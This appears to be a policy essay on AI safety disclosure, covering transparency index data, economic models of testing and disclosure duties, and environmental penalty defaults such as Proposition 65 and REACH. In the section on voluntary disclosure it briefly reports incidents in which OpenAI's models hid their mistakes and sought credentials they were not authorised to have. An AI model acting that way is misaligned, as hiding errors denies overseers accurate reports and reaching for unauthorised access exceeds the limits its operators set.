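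Suppose the numbers 1 to 5 in the five-firm example now measure how well each firm protects outsiders, and that customers bear a tenth of the harm and so pay only 0.1 more for each extra point. If all the firms are silent, this protection adds 0.3 to the price. The best firm could raise that to 0.5 by proving its quality, a gain of 0.2. It will therefore stay silent if disclosure costs as little as 0.25, and so will the other firms. When customers bore all the harm, the same firm gained 2 from disclosure and would have paid 1.2 for it.

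Safety disclosures bring legal and commercial risks, and the reward for making them is small. Without those risks, a gain of 0.2 would be enough to start the unraveling. Some pressure to disclose can come from employees who quit, investors who worry about lawsuits, and victims who sue. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the prospect of one also gives a developer a reason not to write down what it knows.

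This leads to the testable prediction that developers will say a lot about what their models can do, because customers pay for that, and much less about the dangers.

### What AI developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team of university researchers since 2023, measures how much companies tell the public about their main model. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and companies could dispute their scores before publication.

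The results on model testing match the prediction well. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models, but only four published risk evaluations: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. They offer much the same explanation, that capability results help sell a model while risk results can lead to lawsuits. Some of the companies may also not have run serious risk tests at all.

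Outsiders could do little to check even the capability results. Only two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill they are meant to test.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. A range that wide is hard to explain with any simple theory of incentives. Wan and colleagues argue that industry-wide pressures help explain why scores on training data and computing power are so low, but not why IBM earned every point in that part of the index and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They attribute most of the difference to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. xAI and Midjourney could disclose so little and stay in business, which matters more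 for unraveling than why the scores differ.

The kind of customer a company serves may also affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on training inputs as the other nine. Business customers can face legal trouble over a model's training data, so they have a reason to ask about it. Four companies are too few to prove much, and one of them, IBM, may account for much of the difference.

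The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the 17-point drop comes from a harder test, because the researchers rewrote the index for 2025, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and making several others stricter. But disclosure itself also seems to have declined. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2025, even AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

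Users also put little pressure on the developers of models that anyone can download. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Nearly all had a model card, a document describing the model and its limits, and about three-quarters of the models had some safety-specific content. Much of that content was too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" with no description of how it was tested.

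Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related terms in each model's documentation and found almost no relationship with the number of downloads. The developer's identity predicted the count much better. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a model card can mention biological weapons without including anything useful about them. Still, if users rewarded careful safety documentation, we would expect the most popular models' documentation to contain at least somewhat more of these terms.

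### The case that developers already disclose enough

The best argument against a disclosure duty is that some leading developers publish a great deal without one. Anthropic and OpenAI release long system cards that describe a model's tests and safeguards. In the index, they were among four companies that reported risk evaluations at release, and only they and IBM published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

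Developers also disclose unflattering information. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes a week in September 2026 when OpenAI revealed six previously unreported incidents in which its models, among other things, hid mistakes and sought credentials they weren't authorised to have. Anthropic announced the same week that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Anthropic also publishes reports on how people misuse its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recounts that the September 2026 report included a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

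Customers don't obviously pay more for these disclosures, so the argument about who bears the risk can't fully explain them. Anthropic says it wants to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats, and to inform the debate over regulation. A company may also want to reassure its own staff, or to show lawmakers that it can be trusted without strict rules. In the same week as the September disclosures, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and a bill in Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking a ban on superintelligence.

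That makes it hard to say how voluntary the recent disclosures are. The index is better evidence because it assessed the models companies were offering in May 2025, before California enacted its frontier AI law. However, it measures only public disclosures, and some companies may have told governments more in private.

Voluntary reporting also lets the company decide what counts as reportable and when to stop reporting. OpenAI disclosed six incidents, but an outsider cannot know whether there was a seventh, which is Dye's problem again. A company can also choose to disclose less over time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives Meta's score as 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. That fall is much larger than the average, so the new indicators alone are unlikely to explain it.

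Other developers don't seem compelled to follow Anthropic and OpenAI's example, even if the two keep publishing at their current level. When Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI released flagship models, none of them published risk evaluations that met the index's standard. A duty to publish them would have required a good deal more disclosure from these five, while adding fairly little for Anthropic and OpenAI.

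## How disclosure duties change the incentive to test

A duty to publish risk evaluations may also discourage developers from running them, because developers can comply by having nothing to report. Lawyers and economists have studied this side effect since the 1970s, mostly in ordinary sales.

### A test that sellers stop running

Suppose a product is worth 100 to its buyer if it is safe and 40 if it is unsafe. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody knows which is true until the seller runs a test that costs 8. The seller can prove a result, but buyers can't tell whether a seller who discloses nothing has run the test. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

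If disclosure is voluntary, a seller with a good result shows it and charges 100, while a seller with a bad result says nothing. If nobody tests, every product sells for the average, 70. A seller that then decides to test will get 100 half the time and 70 the other half, which averages 85, or 77 after paying for the test, so every seller tests. Buyers then take silence as a sign of a bad result and pay only 40. Each seller now gets 100 or 40, which averages 70, or 62 after paying for the test. No seller gains by skipping the test, because an untested product would also sell for 40.

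Now suppose the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have. If sellers obey, a seller that discloses nothing has not tested, so its product fetches 70. A seller that tests still nets 62, so no seller tests and buyers learn nothing.

Skipping the test does no harm when the product affects only its buyers. The test doesn't improve any product, buyers who pay 70 get 70 of value on average, and each seller saves 8. But suppose an unsafe product would do 60 of harm to outsiders, and a published bad result would tell them enough to prevent it. Testing would then prevent 30 of harm on average and cost 8. The seller would still skip the test, because testing would leave it with 62 instead of 70 and the outsiders would pay it nothing for the warning.

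| Rule | Does the seller test? | Seller's average return | Average harm to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes, but hides bad results | 62 | 30 | 32 |
| Duty to disclose | No | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Duty to test and disclose | Yes | 62 | 0 | 62 |

Voluntary disclosure has the worst outcome because sellers pay for the test and then keep quiet about the faults. Their silence reveals that a product is unsafe, but outsiders need to know what is wrong with it. A duty to disclose does a little better, only because sellers stop spending money on testing. To prevent the harm, the law has to require both testing and disclosure.

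### When silence encourages people to find things out

The classic legal argument for letting people withhold information comes from Anthony Kronman's 1978 article *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*. Kronman proposed that whether courts let a party to a deal withhold what it knows depends on how the party learned it. A mining company that pays for surveys and finds ore under a farm can buy the farm without telling the owner. If it had to tell, the owner would raise the price, and the company would have little reason to survey. Someone who overhears the same fact on a train has spent nothing to learn it, so a duty to disclose it wouldn't discourage anyone from searching.

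Taken literally, Kronman's distinction would let developers keep the results of AI evaluations private, because they deliberately pay for them. But the mining company can make money from what it finds, whereas a developer that learns its model could help someone build a pathogen has mostly found a reason to delay a release. Letting the developer keep such results private makes it less afraid to test, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

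Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, formally modeled how disclosure duties affect the incentive to acquire information. The model distinguishes information that raises the value of the thing for sale from foreknowledge, which only tells people sooner what it is worth. It also distinguishes sellers who investigate from buyers who do. Shavell found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring sellers to disclose is better. Buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, or they won't look for socially useful information, which supports Kronman's view of the mining company.

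The testing example without outsiders is a case of foreknowledge, and under voluntary disclosure each seller wastes 8 on the test. A duty to disclose works for sellers when the information is useful. Suppose a buyer who knows about a fault can work around it, so that an unsafe product is worth 60. A seller under the duty would then get 100 or 60 and net 72 on average after paying for the test, so it would test. If the workaround raised the value only to 50, the seller would net 67 and wouldn't test. Both decisions are right, because the seller receives the whole benefit of the test through the price.

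*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose leads to the best outcome only if sellers start out knowing no more about their assets than buyers do. If sellers already know more before they investigate, voluntary disclosure can do better.

Suppose the example changes so that half the sellers are confident, with reason to put the chance of a fault at 25%, and the other half are worried, with reason to put it at 75%. Under a duty to disclose, a confident seller expects to net 77 from testing, so it tests. Buyers work out that only worried sellers skip the test, and pay 55 for an untested product. A worried seller accepts that price because it would expect to net only 47 from testing. Testing a worried seller's product would prevent 45 of harm to outsiders on average, compared with 15 for a confident seller's, so the duty leads to only the less useful half of the tests. AI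 developers probably have similar hunches about a new model, based on earlier models and on watching the new one in training.

### When hiding bad results leads to more testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) examines whether a disclosure duty can leave society worse off. In its model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to find out how much harm the product does. The cost varies between firms, and only the firm knows its own. The harm falls on consumers, who know the range of possible risks but not the risk of a particular product or whether its maker has investigated.

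If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and withhold bad news. As in Dye's model, consumers don't assume the worst of a silent firm, because it may not have investigated. Under a disclosure duty, firms can't withhold the bad news they find, so information is worth less to them and fewer of them investigate.

Some firms still test their products when they must disclose the results. In the testing example, a result that had to be published was worth nothing to the seller, because it sold one product either way. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model can change their prices and sell more after good results and less after bad ones. On average, this earns them more than selling a product of unknown risk, so firms test if testing is cheap enough, even under a disclosure duty.

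Either rule can be better. A duty makes firms disclose more of what they know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more, which produces more good news and lets people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Voluntary disclosure is better overall if that benefit outweighs the harm from bad news that consumers never hear and the cost of the extra research.

Liability doesn't change this conclusion if firms pay only when they are negligent. In the model, firms take proper care and so owe nothing, which leaves consumers as worried about the risk as before. Under strict liability, firms pay for all the harm they cause, even when they have been careful. Consumers then have no reason to care about the risk, because they will always get compensation, so it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure.

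For the gravest AI risks, though, most of the victims are not customers, which weakens the case for letting firms keep quiet. Suppose customers, who bear little of the harm, would pay 100 for a safe product, 94 for an unsafe one and 97 for an untested one. A seller free to hide a bad result would gain only 1.5 on average from a test that costs 8, so no seller would test, whether or not disclosure is required. Polinsky and Shavell argue that society gets more testing in return for letting firms stay silent, but in this example silence produces no extra testing.

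They also note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require them to disclose as well. Regulators don't know enough to control investigation that well, and the testing rules they write tend to be narrow. American bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

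### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Wendy Wagner, a scholar of environmental law, argued in her 2004 article *Commons Ignorance* that firms often know little about the harm they do to health and the environment because ignorance suits them. Research is expensive, and its benefits go mainly to the public. Its findings can bring lawsuits, new rules and lost sales. A person who sues over an illness usually has to prove what caused it, so a lack of studies protects the firm. Regulators often have to produce their own evidence before they can act, and Wagner found that most environmental laws did little to make firms supply it. (Testing rules for some chemicals, such as pesticides, are an exception.)

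On this account, the risk of litigation deters testing even without a disclosure duty, because a firm has reason not to create files that could end up in court. A disclosure duty adds to that deterrent by making a bad result public sooner and with more certainty.

The usual reply, that firms also investigate for reasons of their own, holds well for capabilities but less well for dangers to strangers, which are what Wagner was writing about. A homeowner looks for termites whether or not she will have to tell a buyer about them, because they are eating her house in the meantime. AI developers likewise have to measure their models' capabilities to tell whether training worked and to persuade anyone to pay for the result. This fits the transparency index, in which most companies published capability evaluations and few published risk evaluations.

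Liability can make a firm want to know about faults, depending on what triggers it. In the original example, if the seller must pay for the 60 of harm to outsiders whether or not it knew of the fault, an untested product brings it 70 minus an average of 30 in damages, or 40. Testing nets it 62, because publishing the fault prevents the harm. If it had to pay only for faults it knew about, it would skip the test and keep its 70. The same problem arises if the seller is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. A seller with less than 16 to lose wouldn't test, because its expected damages would be less than the cost of the test.

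### Taxes, trials and approval for AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem for AI. A developer has designed a system that may harm people who don't use it, and any harm grows with the number of users. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or run a trial on a limited number of people, which may reveal how harmful it is. Later, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society.

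Suppose the system is worth 10 to each user and there are 100 people. Each additional user causes some expected harm to every person, and the developer suffers the same harm as any one person. The developer counts only its own harm, so it will release the system without a trial as long as the expected harm per person is no more than 10. If we count the harm to all 100 people and the developer, a trial is justified whenever the expected harm per person is above about 0.1. Between 0.1 and 10, the developer skips a trial that society needs, even if it agrees with everyone else about the risk. If the developer suffers none of the harm, it never runs a trial to measure it.

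Above 10, the developer runs a trial, but on too many people. It ignores most of the trial's harm, and its optimism makes it expect more profit from a wide release afterwards. This differs somewhat from Wagner's problem because trials in the model expose the public to the system, so a careless developer can run one that is too large as well as skip one altogether.

Economists usually recommend a tax when an activity harms outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging the developer for harm after it occurs works if everyone agrees on the risks. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay little and takes too much risk. Limited liability makes this worse, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can be made to pay. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects. But the right tax would depend on the developer's own beliefs, and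 a developer could lower its tax by claiming to be pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers avoids that problem, but most of them would then run trials of the wrong size.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator control both the trial and the full release. Before release, the regulator either allows the system or caps the number of people who can use it. After the trial, it reviews the results and either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the regulator controlled only the trial, the developer would still release some systems that do more harm than good, even after seeing the results. Approval only after the trial would come too late to stop the developer from exposing too many people during it. In the model, the recommended policy achieves the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

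The first draft, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached a different conclusion. In its model, the developer could also choose how novel its system would be, and more novel systems had more uncertain harms. Approval wasn't sufficient, because developers still built systems that were too risky. Mandatory testing alone wasn't sufficient either. If testing was cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome without requiring approval, even when a developer's liability was capped at its revenue.

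In a September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues added disagreement about the risks. They still found that testing plus approval couldn't guarantee an efficient result, because developers might choose the wrong level of novelty. The version by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed the system was already designed, and the same combination reached the optimum. The 2026 version keeps that assumption. The result is therefore stronger partly because the later versions cover only how a developer should release a finished system. They leave out the choice of what to build, which is where approval had failed before.

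The policy also has limited relevance to disclosure, because everybody in the model sees the results of a trial and the developer has nothing to hide. Guerreiro and colleagues say that extracting hidden information isn't the central problem they address. They measure success by the regulator's beliefs about risk, which assumes that the regulator is the better judge. A trial helps only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If it can't, the regulator has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows. This probably applies to an AI system whose weights anyone can download and keep.

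Guerreiro and colleagues' best real-world example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so without a legal order. We can't tell from one case whether Anthropic chose the right number of users, or whether a less cautious developer would have done the same.

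### Which AI tests developers would run anyway

Developers have little reason to skip tests of coding, reasoning or accuracy, because customers pay for those skills. They also have good reason to check for failures that would embarrass them or drive customers away, and to test whether an intruder could steal the model. A duty to disclose the results of these tests might make developers more careful about how they write them up, but they would still need the results themselves.

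Commercial incentives favor some cybersecurity tests more than others. A developer that sells a model for finding software flaws has to measure how well it finds them, and a regulator can learn something from the same result about what an attacker could do. The developer has less commercial reason to find out how much damage the model could do with its safeguards removed.

Developers are most likely to skip tests that are expensive, interest few customers and could stop a release. Examples include trials of whether a model helps untrained people plan a biological attack, and long studies of whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users, since families already suing chatbot companies could use the findings. But incentives don't fully determine which tests developers run. The four companies that reported risk evaluations in the transparency index did so before any American frontier AI law required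 it, so at least some developers test for dangers that their customers don't pay them to find.

The worry that AI developers will drop safety tests or leave results unrecorded for legal reasons rests on an argument about incentives, not on a documented case. Such decisions would be hard to detect from outside. Polinsky and Shavell point to lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco that centered on what firms had failed to disclose. Plaintiffs can win such a case if they find an internal document, and a firm that never runs a test creates no document for them to find.

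Unrecorded results also make enforcement harder. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government has some chance of discovering whether a firm has the information. If testers give their findings to managers only in conversation, that chance is small, and the developer can learn about a danger while looking as if it never checked. A disclosure duty is then much easier to evade than in the example, where every silent seller really was ignorant.

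Developers can also choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose the law in the testing example requires sellers to test but doesn't specify how, and a seller can buy a weak test for 2 that every product passes. Buyers learn nothing from it and pay 70, so the seller nets 68 instead of the 62 it would get from a real test. The seller has obeyed the law, but the outsiders are no safer. Testing clauses in AI statutes have the same problem, since a weak test can miss a dangerous skill.

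A lawmaker who can't specify the right test could instead require sellers to treat any untested product as unsafe. An untested product would then fetch 40, while a properly tested one would net 62 on average, so sellers would test without being ordered to. If the regulator could also reject weak tests, sellers, who know their products best, would have to devise tests good enough to convince it.

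## Harsh defaults with an exit in environmental and chemical law

Several American environmental laws already work roughly like this, placing firms under a harsh rule and letting them out if they can show that something milder is good enough. In 2006, Karkkainen described five such rules as examples of the regulatory penalty default, a term the lawmakers behind them didn't use. One of these rules came to work this way by accident, and officials deliberately turned another into a penalty default after Congress had written it as a mandatory rule.

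### From contracts to regulation

Most environmental rules are mandatory, and writing them is slow. To limit water pollution, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works through one pollutant and one industry at a time, learning how each industry makes its products and what the best equipment could remove. Until the agency finishes, the pollution is usually legal. Firms therefore gain by withholding what they know or by sending the agency so much data that it slows down. In *Framing Rules*, Karkkainen (2008) calls this an "information bottleneck".

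A regulatory penalty default reverses the firm's incentive to delay, because delay leaves it under the harsh baseline. The firm has to disclose or generate the necessary evidence to get out. When the baseline takes effect only on a future date, the firm also has a reason to act before then.

In *Hadley*, the shipper with an unusual amount at stake identified herself and paid more. Under a regulatory default, the firms with reassuring evidence come forward instead, and the others stay under the baseline. This avoids Adler's objection that people who are likely to injure others won't admit it, since the law no longer needs them to. However, it also makes false claims more attractive, because a polluter that exaggerates its safety gets a milder rule, whereas exaggerating her losses would only raise the shipper's price.

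Suppose the default rule costs a firm 50, the milder rule costs 10, and the study needed to apply for the milder rule costs 8. A safe firm that expects approval will apply, because it pays 18 instead of 50. A dangerous firm can also apply, hoping that the regulator misses the problem. Approval would save it 40, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If the default cost 100, approval would save 90, and that threshold would fall to about 9%. A harsher default therefore gives firms more reason both to disclose and to deceive, so the regulator has to check applications more carefully.

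The regulator also differs from a carrier because a carrier that accepts a bad bargain loses its own money, while an official who approves a weak plan mostly puts other people at risk. Critics of negotiated regulation worry that well-funded firms will dominate the bargaining. Firms also have reason to worry, because they can't switch regulators if this one demands too much.

Finally, the regulator must be able to carry out its threat. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan to meet national air-quality standards, and the EPA must impose its own plan on a state that fails to produce an adequate one. Karkkainen counts this as a moderate success, since the vast majority of states have approved plans. But critics doubt that the EPA has the money and staff to take over if many states refuse. The EPA also relies mainly on the states' own information to review the plans, so a state can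 submit an overly optimistic forecast.

### Proposition 65

Karkkainen's leading example is Proposition 65, which California's voters approved in 1986. The state keeps a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone to a listed chemical. A business that fails to warn can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and both prosecutors and members of the public can sue.

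A business doesn't have to warn anyone if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a chemical that causes cancer, this generally means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The business has the burden of proof. In one case, plaintiffs sued dentists for not telling patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings were harmful, but a California appeals court held that the dentists had to prove the risk was insignificant.

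Factories have particular trouble complying with the warning duty. A paint manufacturer can label the tin, but a plant manager may not know who in the town is breathing the plant's smoke. The plant can post signs, send letters or advertise in newspapers, and a jury may still decide that the warning did not reach the right neighborhoods. Proving that the risk is insignificant requires a scientific assessment that many firms cannot carry out, and an opponent can dispute it in court.

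Industry therefore wanted the state to publish numerical thresholds, which the law allows but doesn't require regulators to set. A business that keeps exposure below the threshold has a safe harbor, meaning it doesn't have to warn anyone. Without a threshold, it has to make its own scientific case and risk losing.

*Toxic Chemical Control Policy* (Roe, 2002) reports that California set 282 thresholds in less than five years, at a cost of about $5 million a year. The EPA was spending about $81 million a year on chemical risk assessment and produced, at most, a tenth as many standards. By 2002, nobody had challenged any of California's thresholds in court, although some were strict. The threshold for lead was at least ten times lower than various federal standards, and makers of taps, glazed dishes and antacids had to do substantial work to meet it.

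Roe was the principal author of Proposition 65, so he had an interest in its success. But a friendly state government is unlikely to explain these results, because the governor during most of this period had campaigned against the law and his administration's first actions under it were hostile.

It is less clear how much new information the law produced. Karkkainen writes in *Framing Rules* that trade associations and firms supplied a great deal of material on toxicity and exposure, while Roe says that most of the research the regulators relied on came directly from the EPA's files. Both can be true, but Roe's account suggests that the law mainly stopped industry from obstructing the use of existing data. That is valuable, because the EPA had produced only seven standards in 20 years under a federal air-pollution provision that raised nearly identical scientific questions. But it is weaker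 evidence that a harsh default makes firms investigate.

Firms also have little reason to test unlisted chemicals, because the warning duty doesn't apply to them and a bad test result could help get them listed.

Between 1988 and 1997, reported air emissions of 261 chemicals listed under Proposition 65 as causing cancer or reproductive harm fell by about 85% in California and about 50% in the rest of the country. California's strict air-pollution rules and environmentally minded voters might explain the difference, so Roe also looked at chemicals that factories had to report under federal law but that Proposition 65 didn't cover. California's emissions of these also fell by about 50%, so the extra decline was limited to the listed chemicals.

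This is fairly good evidence that Proposition 65 mattered. It doesn't rule out the possibility that another California policy aimed at the same chemicals caused the drop, although Roe says no change in air-pollution law explains one this large. Another weakness is that the factories reported the figures themselves.

The best-known problem with Proposition 65 is over-warning. Suppose a sign costs a parking garage $50 and a study of its air costs $20,000. If customers ignore the signs, every garage will put one up whether or not its air is dangerous, and visitors can't use the signs to tell safe garages from dangerous ones. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* notes that people often ignore the warnings despite their visibility. The sign is a cheap way to comply, so the default isn't much of a penalty for these businesses.

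Warnings work better when they reduce a firm's sales. Manufacturers removed lead from taps, ceramics, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles so that they wouldn't have to put Proposition 65 warnings on them. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* uses evidence from archives and interviews to argue that the law had benefits beyond warnings and lawsuits, because it also led governments to regulate particular chemicals directly and to create broader chemical rules. If so, judging the law by how many people read the signs understates its effect.

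Few other states have been willing to copy it. Similar bills failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas, and Karkkainen attributes the failures to strong business opposition. The harshness of a default may make it difficult to enact.

### Habitat conservation plans

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids "taking" endangered animals, which includes harming them. Federal regulations count some kinds of habitat damage as harm. If an endangered butterfly lives on someone's land, the owner may be unable to build there, no matter how much money they lose as a result.

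In the early 1980s, this rule prevented developers from building houses on San Bruno Mountain, south of San Francisco. A two-year study had concluded that the butterflies there would lose their habitat even if nobody built anything. The developers offered to build on less of the land and turn most of the rest into a reserve, where they would remove invasive plants, replant the species the butterflies needed, and pay for upkeep. The US Fish and Wildlife Service liked the proposal but had no legal power to accept it, so Congress changed the law in 1982.

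A landowner can now apply for a permit to harm some animals during an otherwise useful project. The application must include a habitat conservation plan that minimizes and mitigates the harm. The Service can grant the permit only if the project won't "appreciably reduce" the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.

For many years, landowners rarely used this exit. Plans were expensive, the Service had wide discretion to reject them, and the government enforced the underlying ban only occasionally. A severe rule doesn't work as a penalty default if officials rarely enforce it. In the earlier numerical example, the baseline cost a firm 50 and the exit cost 18. If the government enforces the baseline only 30% of the time, the baseline's expected cost falls to 15, so the firm will stay silent and risk enforcement.

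This changed in the 1990s, when Bruce Babbitt ran the Interior Department. He saw that listing the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, as a protected species would threaten construction across much of San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Developers, conservationists and local officials responded by negotiating regional plans that set aside thousands of acres for wildlife and restricted building around the reserves. (The Orange and San Diego plans relied on a different provision of the act that worked in much the same way.) By September 2001, landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans nationwide, covering 30 million acres.

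The plans produced information that a national agency would have struggled to collect. Applicants had to report the species on their land, the numbers and needs of each, the vegetation there and the threats to it. They also had to propose conservation measures specific to the site.

But a plan can satisfy the law without protecting a species as well as the ban would. Karkkainen thinks an alternative should ideally achieve results at least as good as the baseline. The act requires less, since it allows a plan to worsen a species' prospects as long as the decline isn't appreciable. San Bruno Mountain was a favorable case because the butterflies were likely to lose their habitat anyway. The figures for plans and acres measure how often people used the exit, not whether the animals survived. Karkkainen described the plans as promising but not yet fully proven.

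Some southern California landowners complained that the supposedly voluntary negotiations looked like extortion. Karkkainen concedes that the line between a principled penalty default and extortion is fine. The same government department decided whether to protect the bird and whether to approve the plans, so it could both create the penalty and set the terms for escaping it, whereas a carrier negotiating with a miller has no comparable power.

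The act also gives landowners little reason to look for rare animals that nobody knows are there. A survey can stop construction if it finds a protected species and changes nothing if it doesn't. Owners may therefore be better off not knowing, unless they already face the ban and have to investigate.

### The land ban

Congress used its restrictions on burying hazardous waste to put pressure on the regulator as well as on industry. By 1984, the EPA had done very little to set standards for disposing of such waste, so Congress set dates after which firms could no longer bury various categories of it untreated. Firms could still treat the waste and then bury it if the EPA wrote a treatment standard in time, but a much harsher prohibition would apply if the agency missed the date. Lawyers call this kind of provision a "statutory hammer".

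An individual firm could also escape the ban by showing that its waste wouldn't migrate from the disposal site while it remained hazardous. This is close to the basic form of a regulatory penalty default.

Congress required standards for roughly 550 wastes by five deadlines, beginning in November 1986, according to *EPA Cancels Invitations to Its Own Program* (1994). The EPA met every deadline, unlike in the previous decade. When it completed the last set of standards in May 1990, EPA (1990) expected the rules to require treatment of 7 million tons of waste that firms disposed of on the surface and 34 million tons that they pumped into deep wells. It estimated that complying with the last set alone would cost $350 million to $440 million a year. The EPA could delay the ban by up to two years for firms if there weren't enough treatment plants.

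The hammer also gave the waste industry a reason to help the EPA and provide data on how well different treatments worked. A firm normally gains when a regulator is late, whereas a missing standard under the land ban could leave it with nowhere to put its waste. Karkkainen regards the ban as one of the most effective penalty defaults in environmental law.

That judgment rests largely on the EPA having met its deadlines, and the last set of rules had serious faults. In its draft rules, the EPA generally discouraged firms from simply diluting wastes that are hazardous because they catch fire, corrode metal or react violently. It warned that dilution could release harmful vapors, cause violent reactions or leave toxic ingredients in place. But the final rules allowed firms to dilute most of these wastes. Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*,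 attributes the EPA's decision not to address the toxic ingredients to a lack of time and the pressure of the hammers.

In 1992, a federal appeals court struck down parts of the rules because the law required treatment to deal with a waste's dangerous ingredients as well as the property that made it hazardous. The EPA issued replacement standards for some of the wastes the next year. The deadlines had produced rules quickly, but some of those rules lasted less than three years.

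The EPA also tried to excuse deep wells from the requirement to show that waste wouldn't migrate, arguing that such wells would generally pass. The court rejected this because the law required a showing for each site. About 21 million of the nearly 25 million tons of waste covered by the last set of rules went into deep wells, and the exemption would have let the wells' owners escape the ban without producing any evidence about their own sites. A regulator short of time may be tempted to waive the showing that makes a penalty default useful.

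A deadline's effect also depends on whom it hurts. Under some permit laws, an application is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond in time, so the applicant gains from the agency's delay and has no extra reason to help it decide. Karkkainen therefore doesn't count every statutory hammer as a penalty default.

A default can also reduce disclosure if disclosure is the burden that people want to escape. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must publish a detailed statement before they start a project that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen reports that a statement typically costs several million dollars and takes 18 months to three years. Agencies can write a much shorter document if they conclude that the effects won't be significant, and they often change a project to reach that conclusion. In the 2000s, they made about 50,000 such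 findings a year and wrote full statements for only about 250 projects. Karkkainen thinks these changes have made projects less harmful. But the public gets less information about the projects, and agencies don't usually check afterwards whether the promised improvements worked.

### Who has to test chemicals

Proposition 65 does little about a chemical that nobody has studied. Roe reports that 93% of major industrial chemicals in the United States appeared not to have been adequately screened for toxicity. The EPA's inventory of chemicals in commerce listed about 82,000 substances in 2008, and only a small fraction had been through even the most basic screening.

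The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did little to close this gap. The EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to run tests, but it often had no such evidence without those tests. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling the chemical. A company that tested voluntarily might have to disclose the result and then face stricter regulation. This resembles the earlier example in which sellers had to disclose any test results but didn't have to test, so none of them tested.

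Congress amended the act in 2016, and the EPA can now order some tests without first finding that a chemical may be risky, which removes much of the circularity. But the agency still has to choose which existing chemicals to ask about, and companies can usually keep selling them until the EPA restricts them.

The European Union took a different approach in its main chemicals law, REACH, which came into force in June 2007. Its principle is "no data, no market". Companies that make or import a chemical have to collect information on its hazards and safe handling and register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The EU phased in the duty, starting with the chemicals sold in the largest quantities and some of the most toxic ones. By 2018, it was to cover every chemical that a company made or imported in quantities above one metric ton a year.

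The agency can ask for more tests if a chemical looks dangerous. For the chemicals of greatest concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body, a company may have to apply for authorization and justify continued use. A company that doesn't provide enough information can lose the right to sell the product.

| Law | What happens to an untested chemical | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
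| Proposition 65 | It usually stays off the list and needs no warning | The state, by listing it |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, before 2016 | Companies can keep selling it | The EPA, by finding evidence of risk |
| REACH | Companies can't sell more than a small amount of it | The company, by supplying data |

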